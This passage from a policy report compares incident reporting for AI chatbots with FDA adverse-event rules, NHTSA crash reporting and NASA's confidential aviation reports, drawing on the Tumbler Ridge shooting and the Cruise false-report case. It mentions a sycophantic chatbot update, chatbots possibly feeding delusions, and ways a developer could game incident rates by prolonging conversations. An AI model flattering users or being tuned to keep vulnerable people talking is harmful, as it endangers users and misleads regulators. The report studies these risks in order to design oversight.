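| Purpose | To prevent this particular harm | To find causes and prevent similar harm | To show how common a problem is |
| Result of a mistake | Police may question an innocent person | The regulator may investigate an unrelated death | Readers may misjudge the trend |

OpenAI estimates that 0.15% of weekly users show explicit signs of suicidal planning or intent. However accurate it is, that estimate can't help any one of those users. A phone call to the police might have helped in Tumbler Ridge, but the public would not have learned from it how often such cases arise.

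An incident report on Tumbler Ridge would have covered the date of the flag, the reviewers' reasoning, the criteria they applied and the second account. Instead, these facts emerged piecemeal from a newspaper, a letter to ministers and lawsuits. A report would also have had no obvious recipient, since Canada had no digital safety regulator, as the Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy points out in a policy brief.

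Bill C-34 would produce a count of the times an operator notified the police. OpenAI's decision in June 2025 would not have appeared in that count, because OpenAI notified nobody. An operator that reviewed 500 alarming accounts and referred none would report zero, and so would an operator that reviewed none. To tell them apart, the Commission would need the number of accounts that human reviewers considered and decided not to refer, and someone independent would need to read a sample of those accounts.

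### The case for a low threshold

The argument for calling the police early rests on how much worse a missed attack is than an unnecessary call. Let *p* be the probability that a user will attack, *e* the chance that a call would prevent it, *L* the harm of an attack and *C* the harm of a mistaken referral. Calling is worthwhile if

*p* × *e* × *L* > (1 − *p*) × *C*.

Suppose an attack is 1,000 times as bad as a mistaken referral. If a referral always prevented the attack, OpenAI should refer anyone with more than about a 0.1% chance of committing one. If a referral prevented it only one time in ten, the threshold would rise to about 1%. These numbers are invented, but both thresholds are far below what most people would call "credible and imminent".

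Police can also combine a warning with information that a chatbot company lacks, such as earlier complaints or access to guns. If the company bans a user without telling anyone, the danger may remain, and the company can no longer monitor what the user does on that account. The Tumbler Ridge attacker opened another account after being banned.

British Columbia's claim about one telephone call depends on *e* being high, which is hard to know because a call in June 2025 would have come eight months before the attack. MLex's *OpenAI argues Tumbler Ridge shooting lawsuits belong in Canada* (2026) reports that OpenAI asked an American judge to send the families' lawsuits to Canada, arguing that police officers, mental-health providers, school officials and much of the evidence on causation are in British Columbia. Testimony from these witnesses may show whether a warning would have changed what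 anyone did.

### Privacy and false alarms

In *More Transparency Not Police Reporting*, Geist (2026) warns that low reporting thresholds could expose innocent users to police investigations "or worse", and that making companies liable for failing to report would encourage more surveillance. The same standards would presumably extend to emails, text messages and documents stored online, and so to almost everything people write. He would instead require companies to publish their criteria for escalating a case and how many disclosures they make to the authorities each year. If the criteria proved too strict, the government could set uniform ones.

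The privacy objection is weaker for an account like the one in Tumbler Ridge. OpenAI had already scanned the conversations and employees had read them, so a referral would have disclosed them to the police without adding any monitoring. The objection is stronger against a general duty to report with heavy penalties, because companies would have reason to scan more and to pass on doubtful cases to protect themselves.

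False alarms will outnumber real attackers at almost any low threshold, for the same reason that they can outnumber real cases in estimates of mental distress. Kwon says ChatGPT has more than a billion users. If reviewers referred one in 100,000 of them each year, police would receive over 10,000 referrals, nearly all about people who would never have attacked anyone. Officers would have less time for each, so *e* would fall and the sensible threshold would rise. A company's choice of threshold therefore depends partly on how many warnings the police can investigate properly, which the company can't determine alone.

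The Centre for Media, Technology and Democracy adds that mandatory police reporting is a last resort that takes effect only when harm is already imminent, and that it draws attention away from safer design. That is a good reason to require more than police reporting, but it doesn't settle what a company should do once it has identified someone as dangerous.

American courts may decide part of this before legislators do. In a case about a 2025 shooting at Florida State University, OpenAI argues that it could not have known the attacker's plans and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. Lee calls failure to warn a "real theory, and a difficult one", but notes that British Columbia is relying on the allegation that OpenAI's staff had recognised the danger. If liability depends on what a company's reviewers concluded, a company could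 reduce its legal risk by employing fewer of them. A duty to review flagged accounts to a set standard would remove that incentive.

### People in crisis

Warning the police is harder to justify when a user may attempt suicide than when a user may harm others. According to the aggregator Briefly, OpenAI said in August 2025 that it did not refer self-harm cases to the police, out of respect for users' privacy. People who expect a chatbot to alert the police may stop confiding in it, and it then can't suggest that they contact a hotline or a friend. The Epoch Times opinion article *Bill C-34’s AI provisions put privacy and access to information at risk* also predicts self-censorship, and objects that a "crisis intervention service" could include the police.

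Researchers could estimate how many people would stop confiding in a chatbot by asking users whether they know about the referral policy and what they would still disclose. OpenAI could also check whether disclosures of suicidal thoughts fell after it publicised its new criteria, though a fall might equally reflect a change in its classifier.

For children, the alternative is to warn a parent. The June 2026 version of California's SB 1119, as summarised by the California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, would require operators to notify a parent within 12 hours if a child's linked account shows a substantial risk of certain harms. Operators would have to tell the child in advance that this could happen. That is fairer than secret monitoring, but the warning may lead some children to keep quiet, especially if their problem is a parent. Twelve hours is a long time in an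 emergency, and the rule wouldn't cover children whose accounts aren't linked.

The bill's definition of harm is also a problem, because it covers only harms "proximately caused by the use of a companion chatbot". Read literally, the bill would not require an operator to warn the parents of a suicidal child if the operator believed the danger came from elsewhere in the child's life, which is close to what OpenAI argues about Adam Raine. An operator would have to predict within hours what would cause a death, a question that can take courts years to decide afterward. A duty triggered by the danger alone would be easier to follow.

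## Side-effect reports for medicines and medical devices

The Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medicines and medical devices in the United States, requires companies to report serious harm, including death, that their products may have caused. Companies don't have to determine the cause before reporting, because the FDA looks into it afterwards. The FDA calls such harm an adverse event. For drugs, the term covers any harm that follows the use of a product, whether or not the product caused it.

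### From the patient to the database

Suppose a woman starts taking a new migraine drug and is in hospital with liver failure three weeks later. She, her family or her doctor can report this to the FDA through its MedWatch programme or to the drug's maker, but American law doesn't require any of them to.

Once the drug's maker hears of the case, it must report it. It first checks that it has the four things a report needs: an identifiable patient, someone who reported the event, a suspect drug and the event itself. It then decides whether the event was serious and whether it was unexpected. Serious events include death, a threat to life, a hospital stay, lasting disability and birth defects. An event is unexpected if the drug's label doesn't list it, or lists only a milder or vaguer form. For example, liver failure is unexpected if the label lists only raised liver enzymes. The company has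 15 days to report an event that is both serious and unexpected, and can leave the rest for its periodic reports.

The rules for devices don't require an injury to be unexpected, so a manufacturer must normally report even familiar kinds of injury. It must also report some malfunctions that hurt nobody, so the reports include near misses. Greenlight Guru, a compliance software company, summarises the separate reporting duties of hospitals.

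| Who reports | What | To whom | Deadline |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug maker | Serious and unexpected events | FDA | 15 calendar days |
| Drug maker | Other events | FDA | Quarterly for three years after approval, then yearly |
| Device maker | Deaths, serious injuries, and malfunctions likely to cause either if they happened again | FDA | 30 calendar days |
| Device maker | Events that call for urgent action to protect the public | FDA | 5 working days |
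| Hospital | Deaths involving a device | FDA and the manufacturer | 10 working days |
| Hospital | Serious injuries involving a device | The manufacturer, or the FDA if the manufacturer is unknown | 10 working days |
| Doctor or patient | Any suspected side effect | FDA or the company | None (voluntary) |

The long-standing databases for these reports are FAERS for drugs and MAUDE for devices. Anyone can search them, though the FDA removes patients' names.

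### Suspicion is enough

Device makers must report deaths and serious injuries that a device "has or may have caused or contributed to" (Code of Federal Regulations, 2021). *21 CFR Part 803* (Code of Federal Regulations, 2024) defines this to include any death or serious injury that "was or may have been attributed to a medical device", or in which the device may have been a factor. User error also counts, so a company must still report a death or serious injury that happened because the patient ignored the instructions.

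The information can come from any source, including a patient or a journal article. eCFR's *If I am an importer, what reporting requirements apply to me?* requires importers to report when information "reasonably suggests" that a device may have played a part. Uncertainty is therefore a reason to report, but a company may decline if someone qualified to make a medical judgement, such as a doctor or nurse, could reasonably conclude from the information that the device played no part.

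This low threshold is necessary because one case rarely proves that a product caused harm. If every company waited for proof, nobody would collect the reports that might reveal a pattern. To make reporting less risky, the Code of Federal Regulations (2013) provides that a report is not necessarily an admission that the device caused the event. A company can therefore report a death and still deny responsibility for it, although it can still be sued.

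If a similar rule had applied to chatbots, OpenAI would probably have had to report Adam Raine's death after learning of it. The report could have included the company's position that ChatGPT was not to blame, along with the crisis referrals and his earlier suicidal thoughts. A regulator would then have had an account of the case without waiting for a court ruling.

### How reviewers judge cause

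Reviewers of a report ask whether the event began after the patient took the drug, stopped when the patient stopped taking it, and came back if they took it again. They also consider whether the drug could plausibly have such an effect and whether something else could explain the event.

A checklist that Naranjo and colleagues published in 1981 uses points to estimate how likely it is that a drug caused a reaction. If a rash appears after a patient starts an antibiotic (2 points), fades when they stop (1), returns when they restart (2) and has no other likely cause (2), the total is 7, or "probable". The same scoring could be applied to someone who develops a delusion during weeks of talking to a chatbot, recovers after giving it up and relapses on returning to it, but was badly short of sleep both times. Because sleep loss is another possible cause, the checklist would subtract one point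 instead of adding two, for a total of 4, or "possible".

A suicide would score even lower. It might get two points for timing and lose one because the person had other troubles, leaving 1, the lowest score that still counts as "possible". It couldn't earn points for the effect stopping when chatbot use stopped or returning when use resumed, because nobody can observe either after a death. A low score in such a case reflects a lack of evidence and isn't a reason to think the chatbot was harmless.

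### Looking for signals

The FDA also searches for effects that appear unusually often in reports on a particular product. Such a pattern is called a signal, and it is a reason to investigate. One simple way to find signals is to calculate the proportional reporting ratio, which is the share of reports on one drug that mention an effect, divided by the share of reports on all other drugs that mention it.

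| | Reports that mention the effect | All reports | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Drug X | 20 | 200 | 10% |
| All other drugs | 100 | 10,000 | 1% |

The ratio is (20 ÷ 200) ÷ (100 ÷ 10,000) = 10. Evans, Waller and Davis, who described the method in 2001, looked for a ratio of at least 2, at least three reports of the effect with the drug, and a statistical test result that made chance an unlikely explanation. The minimum of three reports matters because a drug with ten reports, one of which mentions the effect, would also have a ratio of 10.

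A ratio of 10 does not mean that drug X makes the effect ten times as likely. The calculation doesn't include the number of people who took the drug. If two million people took it, the 20 reports amount to one in 100,000 users, and if 2,000 people took it, one in 100. The ratio is the same in both cases. (The databases contain no measure of use, so they can't produce rates like crashes per million miles.)

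Reports about other effects also change the ratio. If 800 more people reported that drug X made them feel sick, the 20 reports would be 2% of 1,000 instead of 10% of 200, and the ratio would fall from 10 to 2 even though the original effect was as common as before. A drug that doubled the risk of every side effect might have a ratio of 1 for all of them.

### What the databases miss

Most side effects never reach a regulator. In 2006, Hazell and Shakir reviewed 37 studies from 12 countries and found that reporting systems typically missed 94% of side effects. The middle half of the estimates ranged from 82% to 98%. At those rates, 20 reports could represent about 110 to 1,000 cases, so multiplying the number of reports by a standard correction factor won't give the true number of cases.

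Publicity can have the opposite effect. In 2007, the maker of a thyroid medicine sold in New Zealand changed the tablets' inactive ingredients but kept the active ingredient the same. The authorities had received 14 reports of side effects in the previous 30 years, and received more than 1,400 in the 18 months after the change, as news coverage spread. Some patients may have reacted to the new tablets, but the roughly 2,000-fold rise in the reporting rate reflects attention more than the medicine. In the invented example, 60 extra reports of the effect after a television programme would raise drug X's ratio from 10 to about 31.

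Publicity would especially affect reports of harm from chatbots. A widely covered lawsuit would prompt families to look again at old conversations, and some would find real cases they had missed. Regulators could record whether each event took place before or after the coverage, but they couldn't completely remove the coverage's influence on reporting.

Regulators can also weaken a database themselves. Starting in the late 1990s, the FDA let some device makers send summaries of well-known problems to an internal database instead of filing individual reports in MAUDE, the public one. Kaiser Health News reported in March 2019 that MAUDE had received 84 reports of injuries or malfunctions involving surgical staplers in 2016, while companies had sent nearly 10,000 reports of stapler malfunctions to the internal database. A surgeon who checked MAUDE before choosing a stapler would have been badly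 misled. The FDA ended the programme in 2019 and released the records, which covered more than five million incidents.

Summaries are a reasonable way to handle thousands of similar events, and chatbot developers would probably need them if a faulty update reached millions of people. The FDA's mistake was keeping the summaries from the public.

### What chatbot reporting could borrow

The suspicion standard would transfer easily to chatbots, and it suits them for the same reason it suits drugs. Operators would not have to establish the cause before reporting, as they would under the "proximately caused" test in California's SB 1119.

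A standard form would also work. Much of what the FDA's forms ask for has a natural equivalent:

| Medical report | Chatbot report |
|---|---|
| Product and lot number | Model version, date, and settings such as memory |
| Dose and dates of treatment | Hours of use a day, and when heavy use began |
| Other medicines | Other chatbots, medicines, drugs and alcohol |
| Medical history | Earlier mental illness or suicidal thoughts |
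| Whether the event stopped when treatment stopped | Whether the person improved after giving up the chatbot |

The developer could add what its classifier flagged and what the chatbot replied, whereas drug makers seldom have a record of what happened between the first dose and the injury. But the developer would have to preserve the conversation, even if the user had since deleted it.

Public data would be useful but would need more care, because a few lines about someone's marriage can identify them even without a name. A regulator could publish the coded fields and restrict access to the conversations. Researchers could then calculate a proportional reporting ratio for each chatbot, without knowing how many people use it, to see whether its reports mention delusions unusually often. They would miss a fault that all chatbots share, because if sycophancy contributed to delusions equally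 on every chatbot, each product's ratio would be about 1.

#### No prescriber

People who take a prescription drug have at least one professional who knows what they are taking and may see them again, but most people who talk to a chatbot about their problems have nobody in that role. In November 2025, the FDA's outside advisers discussed mental-health chatbots sold without a prescription and, according to Mondaq, felt strongly that a clinician should be available to act in an emergency and to identify adverse events.

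Other people could fill part of the gap. Wei and Heim cite an emergency-room study in which staff reported most of the newly identified incidents, but patients and families reported some that staff had not. They also describe how farm workers, poison control centres, doctors and laboratories all report pesticide injuries, because the harm can appear far from where the pesticide was used. Emergency departments and crisis lines could ask about chatbot use and send reports directly to a regulator.

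#### Changing models

A tablet made this year should contain the same drug as one made ten years ago, but a chatbot can change quickly. OpenAI withdrew its sycophantic GPT-4o update within days of releasing it, so a report filed at the end of a 15-day deadline would have come too late to protect users from that update. The report could still have helped prevent a later update from repeating the mistake, but chatbots also need faster checks, such as automated tests before and after each update.

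The "unexpected" test has no obvious equivalent either, because chatbots don't come with a label that lists their known side effects. A developer could argue that a case of emotional reliance was expected because its system card had mentioned the risk. The device rules are the better model because they also require reports of known injuries.

#### Users who are already unwell

People take antidepressants because they are depressed, so some of them would have had suicidal thoughts without the drug. Similarly, some people who turn to a chatbot in a crisis would have had suicidal thoughts without the chatbot. Suppose 30% of the reports on a therapy chatbot mention suicidal thoughts, compared with 3% of those on a homework helper. The ratio would be 10 even if the therapy chatbot had made nobody worse and had helped most of its users.

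Trials can resolve this when reports alone can't. In 2004 the FDA pooled 24 trials of antidepressants in children and teenagers and found suicidal thoughts or behaviour in about 4% of those who took the drug and 2% of those who took a placebo. Patients had been randomly assigned to the drug or the placebo, so their earlier illness could not easily explain the difference. The FDA required the drugs to carry its most prominent type of warning. Developers could run similar trials of different versions of a chatbot, with clinicians monitoring the participants.

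### What the FDA has decided since late 2025

The device rules apply to a chatbot only if it is a medical device, which depends largely on what its maker intends it for. The FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Executive Summary* (2025), a background paper for the committee's November meeting, explains that a product intended to diagnose or treat a psychiatric condition can be a device. The FDA can infer this intention from the company's statements or the product's design or distribution. Most mental-health apps are sold as wellness products, and the FDA does not review them. It also chooses not to enforce its rules for some low-risk devices, such as an app that offers psychiatric patients a coping "skill of the day".

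The advisers considered a hypothetical prescription chatbot for adults with major depression. According to FDA's *Digital Health Advisory Committee (DHAC) Meeting Brief Summary* (2025), they wanted trials to measure how often it missed safety events. Once it was on sale, they wanted checks on whether its performance drifted, and clear ways for clinicians and patients to report adverse events. Their advice did not cover ChatGPT because the chair had excluded widely available AI tools from the discussion.

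In January 2026 the FDA revised its guidance on wellness products. *Is AI therapy FDA-approved?* (Moen, 2026), a status tracker published by the maker of a wellness app, reports that the guidance allows claims about managing stress but not about helping to treat an anxiety disorder. The guidance never mentions AI. If two companies sold nearly identical chatbots, therefore, only a company that claimed its chatbot treated an anxiety disorder would clearly have to report a death.

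The FDA has made it easier to try out some products that do make medical claims. Under a pilot called TEMPO, announced in December 2025, manufacturers may ask the FDA not to enforce certain requirements, such as authorisation before sale, while they collect data on how their devices perform. MedTech Dive reports that one participant, Limbic, will offer cognitive behavioural therapy by telephone with an AI voice agent, overseen by a clinician. The therapy is for people with significant depression or anxiety who are on Medicare, the federal insurance programme mainly for older Americans. Limbic will collect data on safety as well as results, according to Fierce Healthcare's *Limbic selected to FDA pilot, will test voice AI therapy*. Unlike ordinary chatbot use, this arrangement has a supervising clinician and a known group of patients.

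In August 2026 the FDA published a discussion paper on medical devices that use generative AI, which composes text or other content. The paper is neither guidance nor a change of policy, according to its web page, FDA's *Considerations for the Regulation of Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices*. It leaves open which AI functions count as devices, according to a law firm's analysis, Covington's *FDA Releases Highly Anticipated Discussion Paper on Generative AI-Enabled Medical Devices* (2026). The FDA also asks in the paper how a manufacturer can detect changes to a model that another company supplies. A therapy app built on such a model could change without any action by the app's maker.

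*Regulating a Moving Target* (Lenz, 2026) discusses accepting more uncertainty before a product goes on sale in return for closer monitoring afterwards. Lenz lists possible checks, including repeated tests and clinicians' reviews of samples, but warns that some may require new legal powers and that the FDA has been reluctant to make this trade. At the November meeting, Michael Abrams of the consumer group Public Citizen had argued against it, saying that the agency too often approves products first and evaluates problems later. The evidence on under-reporting supports his caution, because a monitoring plan that relied on voluntary reports from patients and doctors would miss most of the harm, though the checks Lenz lists would not depend on such reports.

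The FDA received more than 500 comments, according to RAPS's *GenAI*, and has yet to issue guidance on the subject. It has cleared other kinds of mental-health software. *FDA Grants Clearance to Motivista, the First Authorized Treatment for Negative Symptoms* (Kuntz, 2026) describes a prescription smartphone treatment for some symptoms of schizophrenia, to be used alongside a clinician's care. Moen notes that it is not conversational AI. As of November 2026, the agency had authorised no chatbot for mental health, according to *Science & Tech Spotlight*, a briefing from GAO, the US Congress's watchdog. Yet nearly a fifth of Americans aged 12 to 21 said they had used a chatbot for mental-health advice in 2025.

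Speakers at the advisory meeting also disagreed about whether the distinction between wellness and medicine makes sense. Diana Zuckerman, who heads a health research centre, called it flawed because a vulnerable user can move quickly from a mild problem to a crisis. A psychologist from Slingshot AI, which makes the chatbot Ash, argued that existing rules already deal with the main risks of low-risk wellness tools. For reporting, Zuckerman's objection is stronger, because a chatbot can harm users however the company markets it.

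Congress could require reports about chatbots without making every chatbot a medical device. It already requires reports about dietary supplements, which the FDA doesn't approve before they go on sale. Since 2007, supplement makers have had to send the FDA any report of a serious adverse event within 15 business days of receiving it. They must also print an address or telephone number on the label so that customers can report these events.

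## Crash reports for automated cars and confidential reports in aviation

A car crash is easier to recognise than a drug's side effect, and many newer cars record whether software was driving at the time. Since 2021, the National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the American road-safety regulator, has required companies to report crashes that happen while such software is in use. In American aviation, pilots can also voluntarily report their own mistakes to an agency that can't punish them.

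### What carmakers must report

NHTSA used to rely on the news, the police and voluntary reports from companies to learn about crashes involving automated cars. In June 2021 it ordered 108 companies to report crashes, the most serious within 24 hours, according to Inside Global Tech's *NHTSA Amends Standing General Order on Automated Vehicle Crash Reporting* (2021). The current version, NHTSA's *Third Amended Standing General Order 2021-01* (2025), took effect in June 2025 and runs until April 2028.

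The order covers two kinds of software. An automated driving system, like the one in Waymo's robotaxis, does all the driving, at least in some conditions. A driver-assistance system, such as Tesla's Autopilot, can steer and brake but needs a driver to watch the road the whole time. A crash on a public road falls under the order if the system was on at any time from 30 seconds before the crash until the crash ended.

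| Result of the crash | Deadline, automated driving | Deadline, driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| A death, a trip to hospital, an airbag deployment, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or motorcyclist | 5 days | 5 days |
| A vehicle towed away, but none of the above | 5 days | No report |
| Only property damage, expected to exceed $1,000 | 15th of the next month | No report |
| Only lesser damage, if the automated car hit something or was the only vehicle involved | 15th of the next month | No report |

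The deadlines start when the company hears of the crash, even if only from an unverified complaint, news story or lawsuit. Crashes must be reported even when the software wasn't at fault. The Machine Record's *A Waymo autonomous vehicle (Jaguar I-Pace) was involved in a crash* reproduces a September 2026 report about a Waymo car in Atlanta that another car hit from behind at a red light. A passenger said they were hurt. The software probably had little to do with this crash, but the report lets NHTSA judge that for itself.

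Companies that report late, incompletely or untruthfully face fines of up to $27,874 per violation per day, with a maximum of about $139 million for a related series of violations. Complying costs much less. NHTSA's May notice, *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026), estimates that a report takes two hours to prepare and that all the companies together will spend about 19,200 hours a year. That total may be too high, because it assumes more than 9,500 reports and updates a year, whereas companies reported 1,304 crashes in the first six and a half months under the current rules.

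### What the public can see

NHTSA publishes the reports every month without personal details. Companies can ask it to withhold three more items: the version of the software, whether the car was operating in conditions it was designed for, and the written account of the crash. Readers often need these items to understand why a crash happened.

Waymo's account of the Atlanta crash is public, apart from details such as the exact date and the street names. Tesla has been less open. *Tesla's driver assist faces new pressure after two fatal crashes* (Popa, 2026) describes two deaths in crashes involving Teslas that were stationary in live traffic lanes with driver assistance on. Tesla redacted the reasons. In November, *Tesla Autopilot or FSD engaged in three more fatal crashes* (Hill and Parkinson, 2026) reported three more fatal crashes with one of Tesla's two driver-assistance systems on. The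 headline doesn't specify which system, perhaps because the software version is among the items a company can withhold.

NHTSA sees the full reports, so redaction weakens public scrutiny more than enforcement. NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026) says the agency's follow-up with companies helped open seven formal investigations and prompted seven recalls between June 2025 and July 2026.

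The reports are also incomplete, because companies don't have to look for crashes they haven't heard about. Some manufacturers receive data from the car within moments of a crash, while others learn of one only if the owner complains. NHTSA's *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting*, the regulator's guide to the data, warns that a company with better monitoring may report more crashes. A chatbot developer that searched its logs for signs of harm would likewise report more harm and look worse than a competitor that never checked.

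Consumer Reports' *Transportation Department keeps in place vital car crash reporting program* criticised the 2025 amendment for failing to address under-reporting, and for no longer requiring reports of driver-assistance crashes whose only reporting trigger was a towed car. In its May 2026 notice, NHTSA turned down requests to add near misses, mileage and independent verification. It said verification would delay reports, and that it already checks them against police records, news stories and complaints. Delay is a good reason not to verify reports before companies file them, but an auditor could still check a sample afterwards.

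### Crashes per mile

Suppose one company's cars have 30 crashes in 10 million miles and another's have 12 in 2 million. The second company has fewer crashes but twice the crash rate, at six per million miles compared with three. With so few crashes, some of the difference could be luck. The 95% confidence interval is about two to four crashes per million miles for the first company and three to ten for the second.

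The difference could also come from where the cars drive. Suppose both companies have one crash per million miles on motorways and six per million in cities. If the first drives 6 million miles on motorways and 4 million in cities, it will have 6 + 24 = 30 crashes, or three per million miles. If the second drives all of its 2 million miles in cities, it will have 12, or six per million. The second company's overall rate would be twice the first's, even though the two are equally safe on each type of road.

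NHTSA's order doesn't require companies to report their mileage or the number of cars they have on the road, so nobody can calculate crashes per mile or per car from its data. The agency describes the order as an early-warning mechanism and can ask for mileage when it investigates. Leaving these figures out is reasonable if the aim is to find defects, since a single crash can reveal one, but it means the data can't show which company's cars are safest.

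### What to count instead of miles

For a chatbot, the denominator could be users, messages, hours of use or conversations on sensitive subjects. Suppose a general assistant has 100 serious incidents in one year and a companion chatbot, designed for friendship or romance, has 40.

| Measure of use | Assistant's use | Companion's use | Assistant's incident rate | Companion's incident rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
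| Users | 100 million | 10 million | 1 per million | 4 per million |
| Messages | 100 billion | 50 billion | 1 per billion | 0.8 per billion |
| Hours | 2 billion | 800 million | 5 per 100 million | 5 per 100 million |
| Sensitive conversations | 20 million | 20 million | 5 per million | 2 per million |

The companion looks four times as dangerous as the assistant per user, equally dangerous per hour, and less than half as dangerous per sensitive conversation. Each company could truthfully advertise a rate that makes its own product look safer.

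A developer could lower its incident rate per message by having its chatbot end every reply with a question, because people who answer send more messages. It could lower its rate per hour by keeping lonely people talking all night, which may be part of the harm. Sensitive conversations are the closest equivalent of city miles, but a mile is the same length for every carmaker, while the number of sensitive conversations depends on the classifier that counts them. A developer with a looser classifier would count more conversations as sensitive and so report a lower incident rate.

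A rate per user seems the best starting point, because a company can't improve it by making conversations longer. But it counts a person who once asked for a recipe the same as one who talks to the chatbot for six hours a day. Developers could largely fix this by publishing separate rates for light and heavy users.

The order's 30-second window is also hard to apply to chatbots. NHTSA chose it to allow for the handover between software and driver, but harm from a chatbot can come days or weeks after the last conversation. A much longer window would include many unrelated deaths. If 100 million people used a chatbot every month and one in 10,000 of them died by suicide each year for unrelated reasons, there would be more than 800 such deaths a month. A reporting rule would therefore also need to require some evidence of a link in the conversations, such as talk of suicide.

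### The Cruise case

On 2 October 2023, a hit-and-run driver in San Francisco struck a woman who was crossing the street against a red light and knocked her into the path of a driverless car owned by Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors. The car ran over her and stopped. According to Local News Matters (2024), it then failed to detect her underneath and tried to pull over, dragging her more than 20 feet. She survived but was badly injured.

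NHTSA later found that two of Cruise's reports to the agency about the crash had omitted what happened after the impact, including the dragging. According to CleanTechnica's *Cruise And Its Parent Company, General Motors, Must Pay $1.5 Million Penalty*, the video Cruise gave to California regulators ended when the car first stopped.

California's Department of Motor Vehicles said it learned of the second movement from another government agency and then asked Cruise for the rest of the footage. Cruise disputed this, saying it had shown officials the full video. A law firm that Cruise hired to investigate concluded that staff had tried to play the whole video in meetings with regulators, but a poor internet connection had probably interfered. The staff knew about the dragging but did not mention it.

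The department withdrew Cruise's licence to operate without drivers in October 2023. Cruise stopped driverless operations nationwide and, according to Newsday, recalled all 950 of its cars to update their software. It received penalties for the reports themselves a year later.

- In September 2024, Cruise agreed to pay NHTSA a civil penalty of $1.5 million. It also reviewed its earlier reports and, according to NHTSA, added missing details to four of them. The agreement lasts two years, with an optional third, and includes quarterly meetings with the regulator, as the Products Liability Law Reporter notes.
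- In November 2024, the company admitted submitting a false report to influence a federal investigation and agreed to pay $500,000, according to the U.S. Attorney's Office's *Cruise Admits To Submitting A False Report To Influence A Federal Investigation*. Claims Journal (2024) describes this as a three-year deferred prosecution agreement, under which prosecutors hold back a criminal charge while the company meets their conditions. Courthouse News' *Driverless car company admits to lying about pedestrian crash, but escapes prosecution* reports that officials cited Cruise's prompt internal investigation and its offer to cooperate.

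The September agreement also required Cruise, as part of its penalty, to report its mileage, according to Tesla North's *NHTSA Slaps $1.5 Million Fine on Cruise for Crash Reporting Failure* (2024). NHTSA doesn't ask other companies for this figure, which is the denominator needed to calculate a crash rate.

The $2 million in fines was small for Cruise, a subsidiary of General Motors, and losing its licence almost certainly cost the company far more. General Motors stopped funding Cruise's robotaxis in December 2024.

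Cruise owned the cameras, but it could not control all the evidence. The crash took place on a city street, firefighters freed the woman from under the car, and her injuries and the car's final position didn't fit an account that ended when the car first stopped. A private chat seldom leaves such independent evidence. If a user dies, relatives may be able to open the account and read the conversations, but they can't see the classifier's scores or the notes of any employee who reviewed the conversations. A regulator could reliably detect a false report about a chatbot only if developers had to preserve those records and let it inspect them.

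### Aviation's confidential reports

In December 1974, a TWA airliner hit a mountain on its approach to Dulles airport near Washington, killing all 92 people on board. Investigators found that a United Airlines crew had misunderstood the same approach six weeks earlier and narrowly missed the mountain. United had warned its own pilots, but the warning never reached TWA's pilots.

The Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates American aviation, responded by inviting pilots and others to report such near misses. Many were reluctant to confess to an agency that could suspend their licences. In 1976 the space agency NASA, which doesn't regulate airlines, began running the programme as the Aviation Safety Reporting System.

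Pilots, air traffic controllers, mechanics and cabin crew can send reports to NASA. Its analysts read them and may call the sender with questions. They then remove names and other identifying details before adding a selection of the reports to a public database. NASA has received about two million reports since 1976, including roughly 100,000 a year in recent years.

People who report get limited protection from penalties. The FAA will not fine them or suspend their licence for breaking a rule if they:

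- broke it by accident
- sent the report within ten days
- had no other violation on record in the previous five years.

The FAA can still record the violation. The protection doesn't apply to crimes or accidents, and NASA passes reports of either to the authorities with the names attached.

### Does it change anything?

When a report reveals a hazard, such as a misleading chart or a confusing taxiway sign, NASA alerts whoever can fix it, and recipients have often made changes. Patterns across many reports also reveal hazards. For example, they showed that crews often confused 10,000 and 11,000 feet in instructions from controllers, and NASA publicised the problem to pilots. A single airline might not have had enough cases to notice it.

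It is much harder to show that the system has prevented crashes. Flying has become far safer since 1976, but airlines also adopted ground-proximity warnings, collision-avoidance equipment and better simulators in that time. The number of reports can't measure danger either, because pilots have more reason to report a mistake that a controller noticed than one that nobody else noticed.

Aviation can nevertheless achieve very high reporting rates for some events. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that the FAA's reporting systems captured 91% of collisions between commercial aircraft and wildlife, whereas most side effects of medicines go unreported. The rate is high partly because crews usually know when they have hit a bird, and partly because many people can report the same event. At least ten other systems added to the main source of wildlife reports, and the FAA has eight or more voluntary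 programmes for different groups of aviation workers.

### Why NASA runs it

A promise of confidentiality is more credible from an agency that has no power to punish. Wei and Heim give a second reason to keep reports away from the regulator, which may prefer not to hear about problems that make its own oversight look poor.

The National Transportation Safety Board, which has no regulatory power, investigates crashes separately from both reporting systems. It could not offer reporters the anonymity that NASA does, because it needs names, recordings and testimony, and it publishes its findings. To protect against blame, American law instead bars the board's reports from use as evidence in lawsuits for damages. Airlines and manufacturers can take part in its investigations, which gives them access to information about the accident and a reason to cooperate.

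### Which model suits chatbots

Compulsory reports are better for holding companies accountable. A company that leaves out its worst cases breaks the law, and the public can see at least part of what it reports. But people who write for a regulator, and possibly for a court, tend to disclose no more than they must. NHTSA's form would record that a crash happened, but probably not that an engineer had worried about the software a month earlier.

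Confidential reports are better for learning about such worries. Before OpenAI released its sycophantic GPT-4o update, some testers thought the model's behaviour felt slightly off. A confidential report from one of them might have warned other developers about training on users' thumbs-up ratings, although it would probably have come too late to stop that release.

Employees of AI companies would need different protection than pilots do. They have no licence for a regulator to suspend, and they are more likely to fear losing their job or being sued for breaking a confidentiality agreement. A promise of leniency from the government would therefore not help them much. The law would have to stop employers from retaliating and make confidentiality agreements unenforceable against people who report.

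Anonymity would also be harder to provide for people who work on chatbots. Thousands of pilots at many airlines fly the same type of aircraft, so a report can describe an event in detail without revealing who was flying. Only a few companies build the leading chatbots, and perhaps a dozen people reviewed a given account or tested a given update, so a detailed report could reveal who wrote it. An agency could publish general lessons drawn from several reports instead of the reports themselves, but other developers would lose some of the detail they need.

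The two models can coexist if they cover different events, as they do in aviation. Developers would have to report deaths and serious injuries to a regulator, while employees and users could report near misses in confidence to a separate body. In the United States, that body could be the National Institute of Standards and Technology, which develops technical standards and doesn't regulate AI companies. Wei and Heim note that bills in Congress have proposed creating or exploring a voluntary reporting system at the institute.

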